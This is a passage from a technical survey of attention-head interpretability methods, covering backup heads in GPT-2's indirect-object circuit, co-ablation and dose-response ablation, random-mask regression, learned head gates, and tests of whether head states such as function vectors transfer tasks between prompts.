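8. Compare the wording of the conclusion with the experiment. Damage shows that the model depended on the head for those inputs and that replacement. A statement about what the head computes needs further evidence, such as patching with prompts that differ only in the cue.

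## Heads that share the work and heads that take over

Removing one head at a time can miss an important head if another head supplies the same information.

Suppose two heads, A and B, can each give "Mary" a lead of 4 logits over "John", and either one is enough.

| Heads running | Lead of "Mary" | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4 | – |
| B only | 4 | 0 |
| A only | 4 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 4 |

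A scan that removes one head at a time gives A and B a score of 0, the same as a head that has nothing to do with names. Such a scan can also overstate the combined effect of two heads. If the answer needed both heads, removing either one would reduce the output by 4 logits, and adding the two reductions would give 8, although the largest possible reduction is 4.

Testing every pair of heads would detect A and B, but GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs, and a model with 1,024 heads has 523,776. Testing pairs would also miss a group of three interchangeable heads. Researchers therefore need a way to choose which groups to test.

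### The indirect-object circuit

The best-known real case is the circuit that Wang and colleagues traced in GPT-2 small for completing sentences that name two people and then repeat one name. In their main example, Mary and John go to a store, and the model has to complete "John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The model scores the right name above the other 99.3% of the time, with an average lead of 3.56 logits.

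They worked backwards from the output with a method they call path patching. For each head, they took its output from a sentence with three unrelated names and fed it to one later component only, leaving the head's effect on other heads unchanged. They then measured how far the lead of the right name fell. This led them to 26 heads:

| Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 (duplicate-token heads) | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal that the name is a repeat |
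| 2.2, 4.11 (previous-token heads) | Record, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came before it |
| 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 (induction heads) | Use this record to detect the repeat |
| 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 (S-inhibition heads) | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 (name movers) | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| 10.7, 11.10 (negative name movers) | Attend to "Mary" and lower its score |
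| 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 (backup name movers) | Contribute little until the name movers are gone |

Two experiments support this account. In the first, Wang and colleagues replaced the S-inhibition heads' outputs with those from sentences in which the two names had swapped roles. The lead went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model favoured "John" about as strongly as it had favoured "Mary". They also predicted that repeating "Mary" would cause errors in a model that relies on detecting repeats. Adding a sentence that mentioned Mary again raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23.4%, while mentioning John again lowered it to 0.4%.

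They then removed all three name movers at once, and the lead fell by only 5%. Other heads now raised the score of "Mary", and even head 10.7, which normally lowers it, had a positive effect. They looked at the heads with no other role in the circuit, chose the eight with the largest direct effects after the removal, and called them backups. Four behave much like name movers. The other four are more varied. For example, 10.2 and 11.9 copy both names equally, and 11.2 favours "John". Wang and colleagues guessed that dropout during training had made the model robust to missing parts, but they did not test this.

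Two of the eight, heads 9.0 and 9.7, produce exactly the same output when the name movers are removed, because they run in parallel with 9.6 and 9.9 and before 10.0. Their effect on the answer can grow only because later components process that output differently. Layer normalization could cause this, since it divides the residual stream by a measure of its size, so removing some large outputs magnifies the rest.

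The backups also show why a circuit can match the model's performance and still be incomplete. With every other head replaced by its average, the 26 heads reproduce 87% of the lead. A smaller circuit without the backups and the negative name movers comes within about 0.1 logits of the full model. Wang and colleagues proposed a completeness test, which removes the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and checks whether the two still agree. In the two-head example, a circuit containing only A fails because, without A, the circuit has a lead of 0 and the model still has 4. The 26-head circuit passed when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes. But when they searched for the worst set, they found gaps of up to 3.09 logits, so the circuit is still missing something the model can use.

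### Ranking the heads again after a removal

To find backups systematically, a researcher can remove the known heads and then test the others again. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, rank each remaining head by how much the effect of removing it grows. If $S$ is the set of heads already removed, $u$ is a candidate and $z$ stands for the logits, the score is

$$\text{growth}(u) = \mathcal{E}(z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}) - \mathcal{E}(z - z_{\{u\}})$$

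The subscripts show which heads are missing. $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change in the logits as a variance, in which each token counts in proportion to its probability in the intact model:

$$\mathcal{E}(v) = \text{average over prompts of } \sum_i p_i\,(v_i - \bar{v})^2, \qquad \bar{v} = \sum_i p_i v_i$$

A change that raises every logit equally therefore counts as zero, and the researcher doesn't need to know the right answer. In the two-head example, removing B has a larger effect once A is gone, while removing an irrelevant head still has no effect.

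The method takes two runs per candidate head plus two reference runs, for a total of 284 runs for the 141 heads left in GPT-2 small. With 48 prompts, these runs took 5.7 seconds on one graphics card, and the same procedure took six minutes on Llama-3.1-8B.

Gong and colleagues tested whether the ranking recovers the eight backup heads. Here the AUC is the chance that a backup head ranks above a head that isn't one, so guessing gives 0.5.

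| What the ranking uses | AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of removing the head from the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based estimate in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect of removing the head after the name movers | 0.758 |
| Growth in the effect | 0.941 |
| Growth in the effect, with layer normalization held fixed | 0.983 |

The third row shows why the subtraction matters. Some heads are important whether or not the name movers are present, and a ranking based only on the damaged model mixes these with the backups. The backups also depend on which heads are missing. Gong and colleagues found 16 other sets of three heads at similar depths whose removal did similar damage. Removing these instead gave an average AUC of 0.40.

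An AUC of 0.941 still leaves false positives near the top of the list, because only 8 of the 141 candidates are backups. Average precision, which is more sensitive to such errors, was 0.557 out of 1. Wang and colleagues identified the backups by removing the same three heads and looking for large effects. The labels therefore favour this method, which repeats the removal, over one that uses only the intact model.

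Gong and colleagues ran a test that doesn't depend on those labels. They removed the name movers and froze eight other heads at their outputs from the intact model, so that these heads could not compensate. Freezing the eight top-ranked heads caused a further loss of 0.90 logits, compared with 0.57 for the documented backups and 0.27 for random heads, where the results varied widely. The top-ranked heads therefore account for much of the repair.

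The evidence from other circuits is weaker. In 11 of 12 further tests, the growth score correlated positively with the repair measured by freezing, but the average rank correlation across all 12 was only 0.12. Adding the selected heads to an incomplete circuit worked better than adding random heads on all eight other models, but better than adding the next-strongest induction heads on only five.

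### Dormant heads or a standing opposition

Wang and colleagues and Gong and colleagues describe backups as heads that become active after other heads are removed. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that much of this apparent self-repair comes from a relationship already present in the intact model. They say the later component always counteracts the earlier component's signal in proportion to its strength. Removing the earlier component therefore removes this opposition, and a larger disturbance removes more of it.

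Removing A completely can't distinguish the two accounts. In the table, B is either a switch, which turns on only when A is completely removed, or a counterweight, which always writes 4 minus whatever A writes.

| A writes | B as a switch | Lead | B as a counterweight | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (intact) | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 0 (removed) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

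An ordinary ablation study measures only the first and last rows, which are identical for both kinds of B. Conditional co-ablation would find B in either case.

Ahmad and colleagues therefore change the earlier component in steps. They pair each prompt with a partner that has the opposite answer, and define a dose $\lambda$. It is +1 when the component keeps its own value, −1 when it takes the partner's value and 0 halfway between. If $m$ is the average of the two values and $\Delta$ is the partner's value minus the component's own, replacing the value with $v$ gives a dose of

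$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

Suppose a component has the value 5 on one prompt and 3 on its partner. Replacing 5 with the average, 4, gives a dose of 0, which removes the difference between the prompts. Replacing 5 with zero gives a dose of −4, far beyond a full swap. On the partner prompt, replacing 3 with zero gives +4, which exaggerates the original signal instead of removing it. So setting the same component to zero can have opposite effects on two prompts.

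They predict that a later component's contribution to the answer follows a straight line:

$$\text{contribution} = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

If $\gamma$ is negative, the later component is a counterweight, and its contribution rises as the earlier signal weakens. They tested this on true-or-false questions in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, mostly on individual neurons. Of 81 later components, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted to the responses at three doses predicted the responses at two doses in between fairly well, with an $R^2$ from 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. A slightly curved line predicted them better, and the response levelled off beyond a full swap, so the straight line is an approximation for moderate doses.

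Their test on GPT-2 small provides direct evidence about the backup heads. They varied name movers 9.6 and 9.9 together and measured ten heads in the two layers above. Seven responded almost linearly, with reliable negative slopes. But the slope was much steeper for 10.7, the negative name mover (−0.886), than for the next steepest head (−0.127). This supports the account for 10.7, which opposes the name movers in the intact model and does so less when they weaken.

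The evidence for the backups is less clear. Ahmad and colleagues report reliable slopes for five backups, but one, 11.6, isn't among Wang and colleagues' eight. Of the four backups that most resemble name movers, 9.0 couldn't be affected by the intervention, 10.1 and 10.6 had no measurable slope, and 10.10 had a slope of only −0.018. The third name mover, 10.0, could also respond in this experiment, so some backups might stay inactive until it is removed too.

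Gong and colleagues found that the eight backup heads together already add 0.57 logits to the right answer's lead in the intact model, and 1.68 after the name movers are removed. As a group, then, they are neither dormant nor opposed to the answer. Their contribution also grew as the team removed more name movers, which fits a gradual response better than a single switch. But removing whole heads gives only a few data points, and several switches with different thresholds would produce much the same pattern.

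To decide between the accounts, researchers could weaken all three name movers together in small steps and measure each backup's contribution at every step. If the contribution starts rising with the first small reductions, that would support standing opposition. If it stays flat and then rises suddenly, that would support a switch. Researchers could also test for standing opposition without intervening. The name movers' outputs vary from sentence to sentence, so under that account the backups should contribute more where the name movers are weak, after controlling for differences between the sentences. The freezing test can't distinguish the accounts, because both predict that freezing the backups will hurt.

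### Random masks and sparse regression

Conditional co-ablation needs a set of main heads to start from. Bair and colleagues start without one. They disable many heads at once, in a different random combination each time, and use regression to estimate how much each head matters. Borrowing from compressed sensing, a theory of how to recover a signal with few non-zero entries from few measurements, they solve

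$$\min_{x}\; \frac{1}{2M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\Big(y_i - \beta_0 - \sum_h \Phi_{ih}\,x_h\Big)^2 + c\sum_h |x_h|$$

Here $y_i$ is the model's accuracy in test $i$, $\Phi_{ih}$ is 1 if that test disabled head $h$, and $x_h$ is the estimated effect of disabling it. The last term, a lasso penalty, pushes most estimates to exactly zero. The method works best when each head is disabled in about the same number of tests.

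They compared it on Llama-3.1-8B with two slower searches. One removes each of the 1,024 heads separately and selects the five whose removal does the most damage. The other, a greedy search, removes the single head whose loss does the most damage, tests all the remaining heads with that one gone, and repeats this until it has removed five. The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, after disabling the five heads each method chose.

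| Task | Greedy search (5,120 tests) | Single scan (1,024 tests) | Random masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 55.4 | 47.9 | 48.4 (100 tests) |
| Writing code | 20.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 (200 tests) |
| Swearing | 87.5 | 59.9 | 85.4 (200 tests) |
| Rhyming | 59.3 | 43.4 | 34.5 (100 tests) |

Random masks did nearly as well as the single scan, or better, on three of the four tasks, with a fraction of the computation. They were less reliable at identifying individual heads. With 100 tests, the method recovered on average only a third of the single scan's top five mathematics heads, and with 300 tests about half. Bair and colleagues explain that two heads, L16H21 and L15H13, account for 35 points of the damage, so which heads fill the other three places in the top five is partly due to chance.

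The regression assumes that the effects of different heads add up, but they don't when heads can replace each other. Suppose each test disables each head independently with probability $p$. In the two-head example, disabling A does damage only when B is also disabled, so its average effect is $4p$. With $p = 0.1$, the regression would give A and B an effect of 0.4 logits each, a tenth of their combined effect, and the penalty might reduce this to zero. Random masks can therefore detect interchangeable heads that a single scan misses, but they understate these heads' effects. A larger $p$ would help in the toy example but might disable so much of a real model that it no longer works.

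The heads it selects are also not enough by themselves. In preliminary experiments, Bair and colleagues kept the selected heads and disabled most of the others, and the model did poorly.

### Learning a gate for every head

Another approach is to train a gate between 0 and 1 on each head's output, as Voita and colleagues did to prune translation models. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) leave the rest of the model unchanged and train the gates to make the correct text more probable. This doesn't require special prompt pairs or labels for what a head might do. Fitting the gates takes minutes, even for models with billions of parameters.

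A gate near 1 is ambiguous because the head might be useful or might make no difference. Nam and colleagues therefore fit the gates twice from the same starting point, once with mild pressure to open them and once with mild pressure to close them.

| Gate under pressure to open | Gate under pressure to close | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Facilitating: the task needs the head |
| Low | Low | Interfering: the head hurts the task |
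| High | Low | Irrelevant: the head makes little difference |

They checked these labels by switching heads off in order. Removing facilitating heads made the correct text less probable, removing interfering heads made it more probable, and removing irrelevant heads changed little.

The labels often changed from one fit to the next. The table shows the percentage of heads labeled facilitating in all ten fits and the percentage labeled facilitating in at least one.

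| Task | Llama-3.2-1B, all / any | Llama-3.1-8B, all / any |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 1.2 / 72.1 | 1.4 / 68.5 |
| Common sense | 3.9 / 56.6 | 18.7 / 60.3 |
| Mathematics | 38.3 / 81.1 | 25.3 / 75.0 |

Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain several groups of heads that can each do the task, with little overlap between them. The two-head example would produce this pattern. Training that favors closing heads can shut either A or B but not both, and which one stays open depends on where the fit started. A would then count as facilitating in one fit and irrelevant in another. Noise in the fitting could produce the same pattern, so the variation alone doesn't prove redundancy. A direct check is to find two heads that swap labels between fits and remove both at once.

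They also trained gates to disable a task when it was given through examples but preserve it when it was given through a written instruction, and vice versa. For making nouns plural, disabling the task with examples cut accuracy from 98% to 0%, but accuracy with instructions also fell, from 98% to 21%. The reverse separated the two much better, with accuracy falling to 0% with instructions but only to 92% with examples. So the two abilities use partly different heads, but how far they can be separated depends on the task.

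### Minimal sufficient sets

Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty (2025), in *K-MSHC*, build redundancy into the definition of the group. They look for the smallest set of heads such that the model does badly without the set, but putting back any $K$ of its members restores a chosen level of performance. With $K = 1$, A and B form such a set. Without the first condition, any set of $K$ heads would qualify, since putting all of them back restores the full model.

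Their search has two stages:

1. Disable all the heads in five neighbouring layers at a time, and keep the quarter of layers whose removal hurts most. The heads in these layers are the candidates.
2. Disable all the candidates, then put back random subsets of half of them. If the worst of ten subsets falls below the required level, discard its members. Otherwise, halve the size of the subsets. Stop when subsets of $K = 10$ heads pass.

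The search uses one evaluation for each window of layers and ten for each round of pruning. Chowdhary and colleagues repeated the search 20 times on Gemma-9B for each of three tasks. They measured performance with a linear classifier that separates right from wrong examples using the model's final vector.

| Task | Full model | Without the critical layers | Required level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking sums | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
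| Grammar | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Word problems | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

The last column follows from their decision to require a set to recover only a quarter of the lost performance. A set can therefore count as sufficient for checking sums when the classifier is right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. As with any probe, even a high score doesn't show that the model uses the information.

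Different runs found different heads, so Chowdhary and colleagues suggest that several equivalent groups may exist. Some heads appeared in almost every run for grammar or for sums, but the two tasks shared hardly any of these. Among heads that appeared less consistently, the tasks shared about 20%. The consistent heads are the better candidates for further study, since a head that appears in only one run may have survived the random pruning by chance.

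### When removing heads helps

Some heads lower a model's performance on a task. In *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) looked for sets of up to three heads whose removal improves a model without retraining. They removed each head separately, kept the ten best removals, and tested all 165 pairs and triples of those ten. They chose the best removal on one set of examples and measured its effect on another.

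All twelve combinations of model and task improved. On arithmetic, SmolLM3 rose from 70.4% to 83.5%. Llama-3.2-3B rose from 68.0% to 74.3% on arithmetic and from 47.8% to 53.0% on writing code. Most of the other gains were between one and three points. Some of these could individually be due to chance, but it is hard to explain improvement in all twelve combinations on new examples by chance.

Nguyen and colleagues also show how successful training could produce such heads. Suppose one task should ignore a certain feature and another should multiply it by 2. A model that must use the same multiplier for both will learn a multiplier of 1, with a squared error of 1 on each task. If a single head carries the feature, removing that head changes the multiplier to 0, which lowers the error on the first task to 0 and raises the error on the second to 4. The head therefore reduces the total error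 from 4 to 2, although it hurts the first task. They prove that training can produce this arrangement in a simplified attention model, but don't claim that it explains the gains in real models.

This also makes ablations harder to interpret, because a head whose removal improves a score may still help the model in ways the score doesn't measure. Wang and colleagues suggest, for example, that negative name movers help the model avoid being confidently wrong.

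### When "one head" is a fair description

Crediting one head with a task is fair if removing it does large and specific damage on new examples and no other group of heads can do the same work. If removing the head does little damage, that shows only that the model can do without it while the other heads are running.

Whether to single out one head also depends on the claim. In GPT-2 small, 10.7 can reasonably be called the main head opposing the name movers, because its slope is seven times the next largest. But it would be wrong to say that one head supplies the name, since the model usually still gets the answer right without any of the three name movers. In Llama-3.1-8B, much of the arithmetic depends on a pair of heads. Earlier work cited by Bair and colleagues found that L16H21 tends to attend to the first number in a sum and L15H13 to the second, so calling either one "the arithmetic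 head" would leave out the other's role.

Before crediting a single head, researchers should remove it and scan the remaining heads again, which takes 143 more runs on GPT-2 small. If another head's effect grows sharply, the next step is to remove both and report them together. If repeated searches select the head only some of the time, it is more accurate to call it part of one group of heads that can do the task.

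## Testing whether a head carries a computation into a new prompt

A model can depend on a head that doesn't encode which operation to perform. The head might keep the numbers available, or support an answer that other components have already determined. To test whether the head encodes the operation, a researcher can copy its state from a prompt for one operation into a prompt for another, such as from addition to subtraction. If the state encodes addition, the model should then add the numbers in the subtraction prompt.

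Quirke ran this test on three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. The prompts covered five kinds of simple computation: arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of numbers (such as odd or even), dates and clock times. Quirke ranks four kinds of evidence for a head's role, from lowest to highest: damage when the head is removed (necessity), readable task information (decodability), repair in the same prompt, and transfer to another prompt.

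### The clock problem

To find candidates, Quirke removed each head and subtracted the largest damage to any other family from the damage to the target family:

$$s_h = \Delta_{\text{target}}(h) - \max_{f \neq \text{target}} \Delta_f(h)$$

In Qwen, removing the five heads selected for clock times lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats, leaving about 15% of its original probability. The drop for any other family was at most 0.486 nats.

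Restoring the activation of the top-ranked head, L0H0, at the prompt positions repaired 82% of the damage from removing it, while restoring it at the answer positions repaired only 6%. For all five heads together, the figures were 72% and 48%. L0H0 therefore matters mainly while the model processes the question, which is when a state that selects the operation would have to act.

The transfer test needs several controls. Suppose the target prompt is "What time is it 2 hours before 5:00?", which has the answer 3:00. These invented sources show the comparisons:

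| Comparison | Source prompt | Source answer | What an effect would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | 2 hours after 5:00 | 7:00 | Transfer of addition, if the controls have less effect |
| Same computation | 4 hours before 9:00 | 5:00 | The state carries the source's numbers or wording |
| Same answer | 2 hours after 1:00 | 3:00 | The state carries an answer or general context |
| Same prompt | The target itself | 3:00 | The copying procedure disturbs the model |

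A further control makes a random change of the same size.

Moving L0H0's state from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the source answer by 1.209 nats, making that answer about 3.4 times as likely. In a control where the source prompt asked for the same operation as the target, the corresponding score rose slightly more, by 1.338 nats. Moving the state also made impossible answers and answers in the wrong format more likely, along with answers that fitted the source operation. Quirke concludes from these controls that the state carried broad context from the source prompt, not addition.

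This may be because L0H0 is in the first layer, so it can gather information only from the token embeddings. Copying its output at every prompt position could bring over the source's numbers along with the word "after".

### No head passed all four tests

The table shows the main heads the model needed while reading the prompt. The repair figures are for the best range of prompt positions.

| Model and task | Head | Damage repaired | Change in source answer (nats) |
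|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, times | L0H0 | 82% | +1.209 (control +1.338) |
| Llama, digits | L0H5 | 100% | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparison | L8H11 | 95% | −0.210 |
| Llama, comparison | L6H4 | 104% | −0.015 |
| Mistral, dates | L25H12 | 102% | +0.001 |
| Mistral, comparison | L8H1 | 95% | +0.126 (controls similar) |

Quirke also required the top-ranked answer to change, because a small rise in one score doesn't amount to a new computation. Moving all five comparison heads in Mistral changed the top answer in 9.9% of prompts. But accuracy fell from 73% to 64.5%, and a same-answer control lowered it more, from 72.5% to 60%, so the intervention was disrupting the model rather than redirecting it.

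Some important heads had a different role. Qwen's main arithmetic head, L23H12, seems to support the chosen answer, whatever the operation. Removing it made 9.2% of arithmetic answers wrong. It was needed almost entirely at the answer positions, where restoring it repaired all the damage. Removing it also made as many as 10% of answers wrong in another family, mostly clock times.

The evidence for decodability is weaker than the evidence for necessity. Probes on the selected groups of heads identified the family with 76–93% accuracy, but random heads from the same layers did as well or better. Identifying the family is easier than identifying the operation. For Mistral's L8H1, the probe recognized comparison prompts but identified the specific comparison only 4% of the time. For L25H12, it identified the date operation 56% of the time, when the main choice was between "before" and "after".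 These heads' states may not distinguish the operations, which would explain why they fail to transfer them. The two heads are therefore weak examples of readable operations that don't transfer.

### How far the negative result reaches

Quirke ran the full transfer test in roughly 8 of the 15 combinations of model and family. Each family had only 25 items with fixed templates, and the head-transfer results lack complete confidence intervals. The tests didn't cover feed-forward layers or larger groups of heads.

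A negative result is informative only if the method can detect a state that does transfer. Quirke tried two positive controls. In the first, a direction known to carry a task raised Qwen's success rate from 26.7% to 80% on prompts that left the task open. When the prompt asked for the opposite task, the success rate stayed at 0%. The heads were tested in this harder setting, where their state had to override an instruction.

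The second control used a tiny transformer trained to add and subtract. In one of three training runs, the model stored the operation compactly in its residual stream. Changing that state made the model switch operations 94% of the time, compared with 33% for the strongest control. The other two runs formed no strong state of this kind, so they couldn't test the method. Neither control shows that the method would detect an operation held in a real model's attention heads when the prompt requires something else.

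Quirke also tried to change the inner operation in problems such as $(a+b) \times c$, using a direction in Qwen's residual stream. A probe could easily read the operation, but none of the 32 attempts to switch it each way produced the other operation's answer. This is compatible with a true success rate of up to 10.9% each way. The attempts to switch it one way barely affected the model, so their failure is less informative.

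### Function vectors

Head states do transfer in other experiments. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) looked for heads that carry a task from a list of examples, such as words paired with their opposites. The researchers recorded each head's average output over many correct lists. They then shuffled the answers in the lists, so that the examples no longer showed the task, and replaced one head's output with its recorded average. A head's score was the resulting rise in the probability of the right answer.

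The sum of the average outputs of the highest-scoring heads is the function vector for task $t$:

$$v_t = \sum_{h \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{h}_t$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the chosen set of heads, and $\bar{h}_t$ is a head's average output for the task. For GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, the set had ten heads. Todd and colleagues added the vector to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the model, and measured accuracy on six tasks. They used only questions that the model could answer when it saw ten examples.

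| Model | No examples, before → after | Shuffled examples, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5% → 57.5% | 39.1% → 90.8% |
| Llama 2, 70B | 8.2% → 83.8% | 52.3% → 96.5% |

The vector is an average over many questions, so it can't contain the answer to a new one. It could still promote a type of answer, such as capital cities. To test this, Todd and colleagues built new vectors that promoted the same top 100 words as the originals. For capitals, the rebuilt vector reached 58.1% accuracy, compared with 83.2% for the original. For opposites, the rebuilt vector reached only 4.8%, compared with 48.2% for the original, which must therefore hold more than a list of likely answers.

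Most of these tests supplied a task that the prompt had left out, but one included a conflicting cue. After the words "can be understood as a synonym for", GPT-J gave the opposite of the given word in 2.4% of cases. Adding the vector for opposites raised this to 52.7%. A head-based state can therefore sometimes override the text, although Quirke's control did not. One possible reason for the difference is that Todd and colleagues kept adding the vector as the model generated each further token. Directions in the residual stream can also override requests for a particular programming language or library, though less reliably for rarer libraries, according to *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control* (2026).

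Function vectors also show that the ladder's steps need not come in order. *Steerable but Not Decodable* tested 72 combinations of task and model. In ten, adding a task vector worked even though applying the model's output matrix to any intermediate layer didn't give the right answer. The reverse happened in only three. The vectors also worked across different wordings, usually losing less than ten percentage points on the best tasks. However, every wording named the task, so the vectors were strengthening an existing request instead of replacing it.

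### Induction heads and function-vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They took the 2% of heads with the highest scores for each type. Seven models had no head in both groups, and the overlap in the other five was 5–15%. The two scores were still related, since function-vector heads typically had higher induction scores than about 90–95% of all heads.

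This relationship can make induction heads look more important than they are. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the top induction heads, the models got worse at few-shot tasks, in which a prompt demonstrates a task with a few examples. When they removed only induction heads that were not also function-vector heads, performance in models above 1 billion parameters dropped about as much as when they removed random heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still made performance considerably worse.

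The result depends on how in-context learning is measured. Olsson and colleagues' measure compares a model's predictions of the 500th and 50th tokens of a text. On this measure, removing induction heads hurt in-context learning more than removing function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the gap narrowed as models got larger. Induction heads seem to help a model use earlier text in general, while function-vector heads matter more for performing a demonstrated task.

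The few-shot comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt selected them for their effect on few-shot tasks but chose induction heads by their attention to random tokens. They reduced this advantage by using 26 tasks to choose heads and 19 others to test them.

In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads first behaved like induction heads, but no head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction may help a model learn the later mechanism. They also consider whether the heads that changed still do induction alongside other functions, which would lower their measured induction scores.

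### Causal effect and a stable representation

A head that can start a task may represent that task differently in each prompt format. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, tested seven relations, such as opposites and plurals, in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple choice. They ranked the heads of four models in two ways. The first was by the effect of copying a head's average output into a corrupted prompt, which is how heads are chosen for function vectors. The second was by how much more similar a head's outputs were for prompts with the same relation than for prompts with different relations, regardless of format.

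The two rankings selected mostly different heads. In the four models, the two top-20 lists shared 1, 0, 4 and 1 heads. The separation is not complete, because the two top-100 lists for Llama 3.1 8B shared 28 heads, compared with about ten expected by chance.

Opiełka and colleagues then built one vector from each type of head and added it to prompts containing two competing tasks. Each prompt gave three examples of one relation, followed by two translations into French. For "salty", Llama 3.1 70B favoured the French translation and gave "sweet" only a 2% probability. The table shows the largest effect of adding vectors for opposites.

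| Format that supplied the vector | Causal heads | Format-stable heads |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions, English | "sweet" +56 points | "sweet" +49 points |
| Open questions, French | Start of a French word +31 points | "sweet" +54 points |
| Multiple choice | An opening bracket +53 points | "sweet" +35 points |

The causal heads carried the format along with the relation, so a failed transfer between formats is weak evidence that a head carries no task information. The format-stable heads usually had smaller effects within one format but more consistent ones across formats. They had little effect when the prompt contained no examples, so they seem able to strengthen a task already present but not to start one.

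### Overriding an explicit request

The successful test most similar to the one Quirke's heads failed is in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, by Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025). They gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model a list and asked it to find, say, the fruit. They then copied the queries of selected heads into a prompt that had a different list and asked for the vehicle. These heads attended to the fruit in the new list instead of the vehicle.

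The two lists had no items in common, so the expected answer differed from both prompts' own answers. This largely rules out that the heads only carried over the source answer. A clock test could use the same design by copying a state from "2 hours after 8:00" into "2 hours before 5:00". If addition transferred, the model would answer 7:00, while the prompts' own answers are 10:00 and 3:00.

Moving 79 heads made the model rank the expected item above the others in 86.3% of cases. Moving the same number of random heads never did this, and moving function-vector heads did so in 0.2% of cases. Removing the 79 heads lowered accuracy from 100% to 22.5% on questions the model had previously answered correctly, so the group was also necessary. Moving a single head often had too little effect to change the answer.

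The same heads also worked when the request was for a person's profession (83.6%), but not for a rhyming word (4.1%). They failed almost completely when the question came before the list. There, the model seems to mark each item as a match or not while reading it, then look up the item marked as a match. Whether a task depends on a portable state can therefore change with the position of the question.

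### A successful transfer can still be unnatural

A large enough state may force an answer without recreating what the model normally does. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested function vectors for past tenses in Qwen and for Spanish translation in Llama. The vectors were 77 and 26 times as large, respectively, as the typical difference at that layer between prompts with correct and shuffled examples. They produced 54% and 82% of the effect of restoring the correct activations through all later layers. Scaled down to that typical difference, they produced less than 2%.

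Shih and colleagues chose the settings for a strong effect, so these ratios may not be typical. In Llama, other directions of the same size had little effect, so size alone can't explain the success there. In Qwen, three other directions worked at least as well as the function vector, so that result is poor evidence that the function vector transferred a specific task.

They also give an example of stronger evidence. They trained models to write down a changing state after each move in a puzzle, then edited the internal value of one written state. The main model applied the next move to the edited value in 80% of cases on one version of the puzzle and 91% on another, compared with about 2% for random edits. When they changed the next move, the result changed to match, which would not happen if the edit merely pushed the model towards a fixed answer.

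### What separates the successes from the failures

| Experiment | What moved | How the heads were chosen | Target prompt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quirke | States of one to five heads | Damage when removed | Asks for another operation | No clean transfer |
| Todd and colleagues | Average outputs of 10 to 100 heads | Effect when copied | Usually leaves the task open | Strong transfer |
| Sen Sharma and colleagues | Queries of 79 heads | Effect when copied | Asks for another category | 86.3% |
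| Opiełka and colleagues, causal heads | Summed average outputs | Effect when copied | Shows two tasks | Works best within one format |
| Opiełka and colleagues, format-stable heads | Summed average outputs | Similar outputs across formats | Shows two tasks | Smaller but steadier effects |

The experiments differ most consistently in how the researchers chose heads. Most of the successful ones looked for heads whose states had an effect when copied, while Quirke looked for heads whose removal hurt performance. Removing a head can hurt performance because the head maintains context or supports an answer, and it can do either without performing an operation that transfers to a new prompt.

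Competing instructions make transfer harder, but they can't be the whole explanation, because the list-processing heads worked despite them. The number of heads probably matters, because other heads can restore the original answer when only one changes. Averaging also helps by removing details of individual prompts, such as the times in a clock problem. The state's position in the prompt matters too. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) found that effective function vectors came mainly from the colon just before an answer.

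No experiment has varied these factors one at a time. A direct comparison would use Quirke's prompts and models, choose one group of heads by damage and another by the effect of copying, and average both groups' states over many training prompts. If only the second group transferred the operation to new prompts, the choice of heads would explain much of the difference. If both groups failed, the tasks, the models or the explicit competing instruction would be a more likely cause.

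## Explaining why a head attends where it does

In the list-processing experiment, changing the heads' queries redirected their attention from vehicles to fruit. This showed that the queries affect where the heads attend, but not which part of a query is responsible or what that part matches in the keys. Attention weights are themselves computed, so even if the weights explain the model's output, we still have to explain why the model computes those weights.

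### Splitting the score into pairs of features

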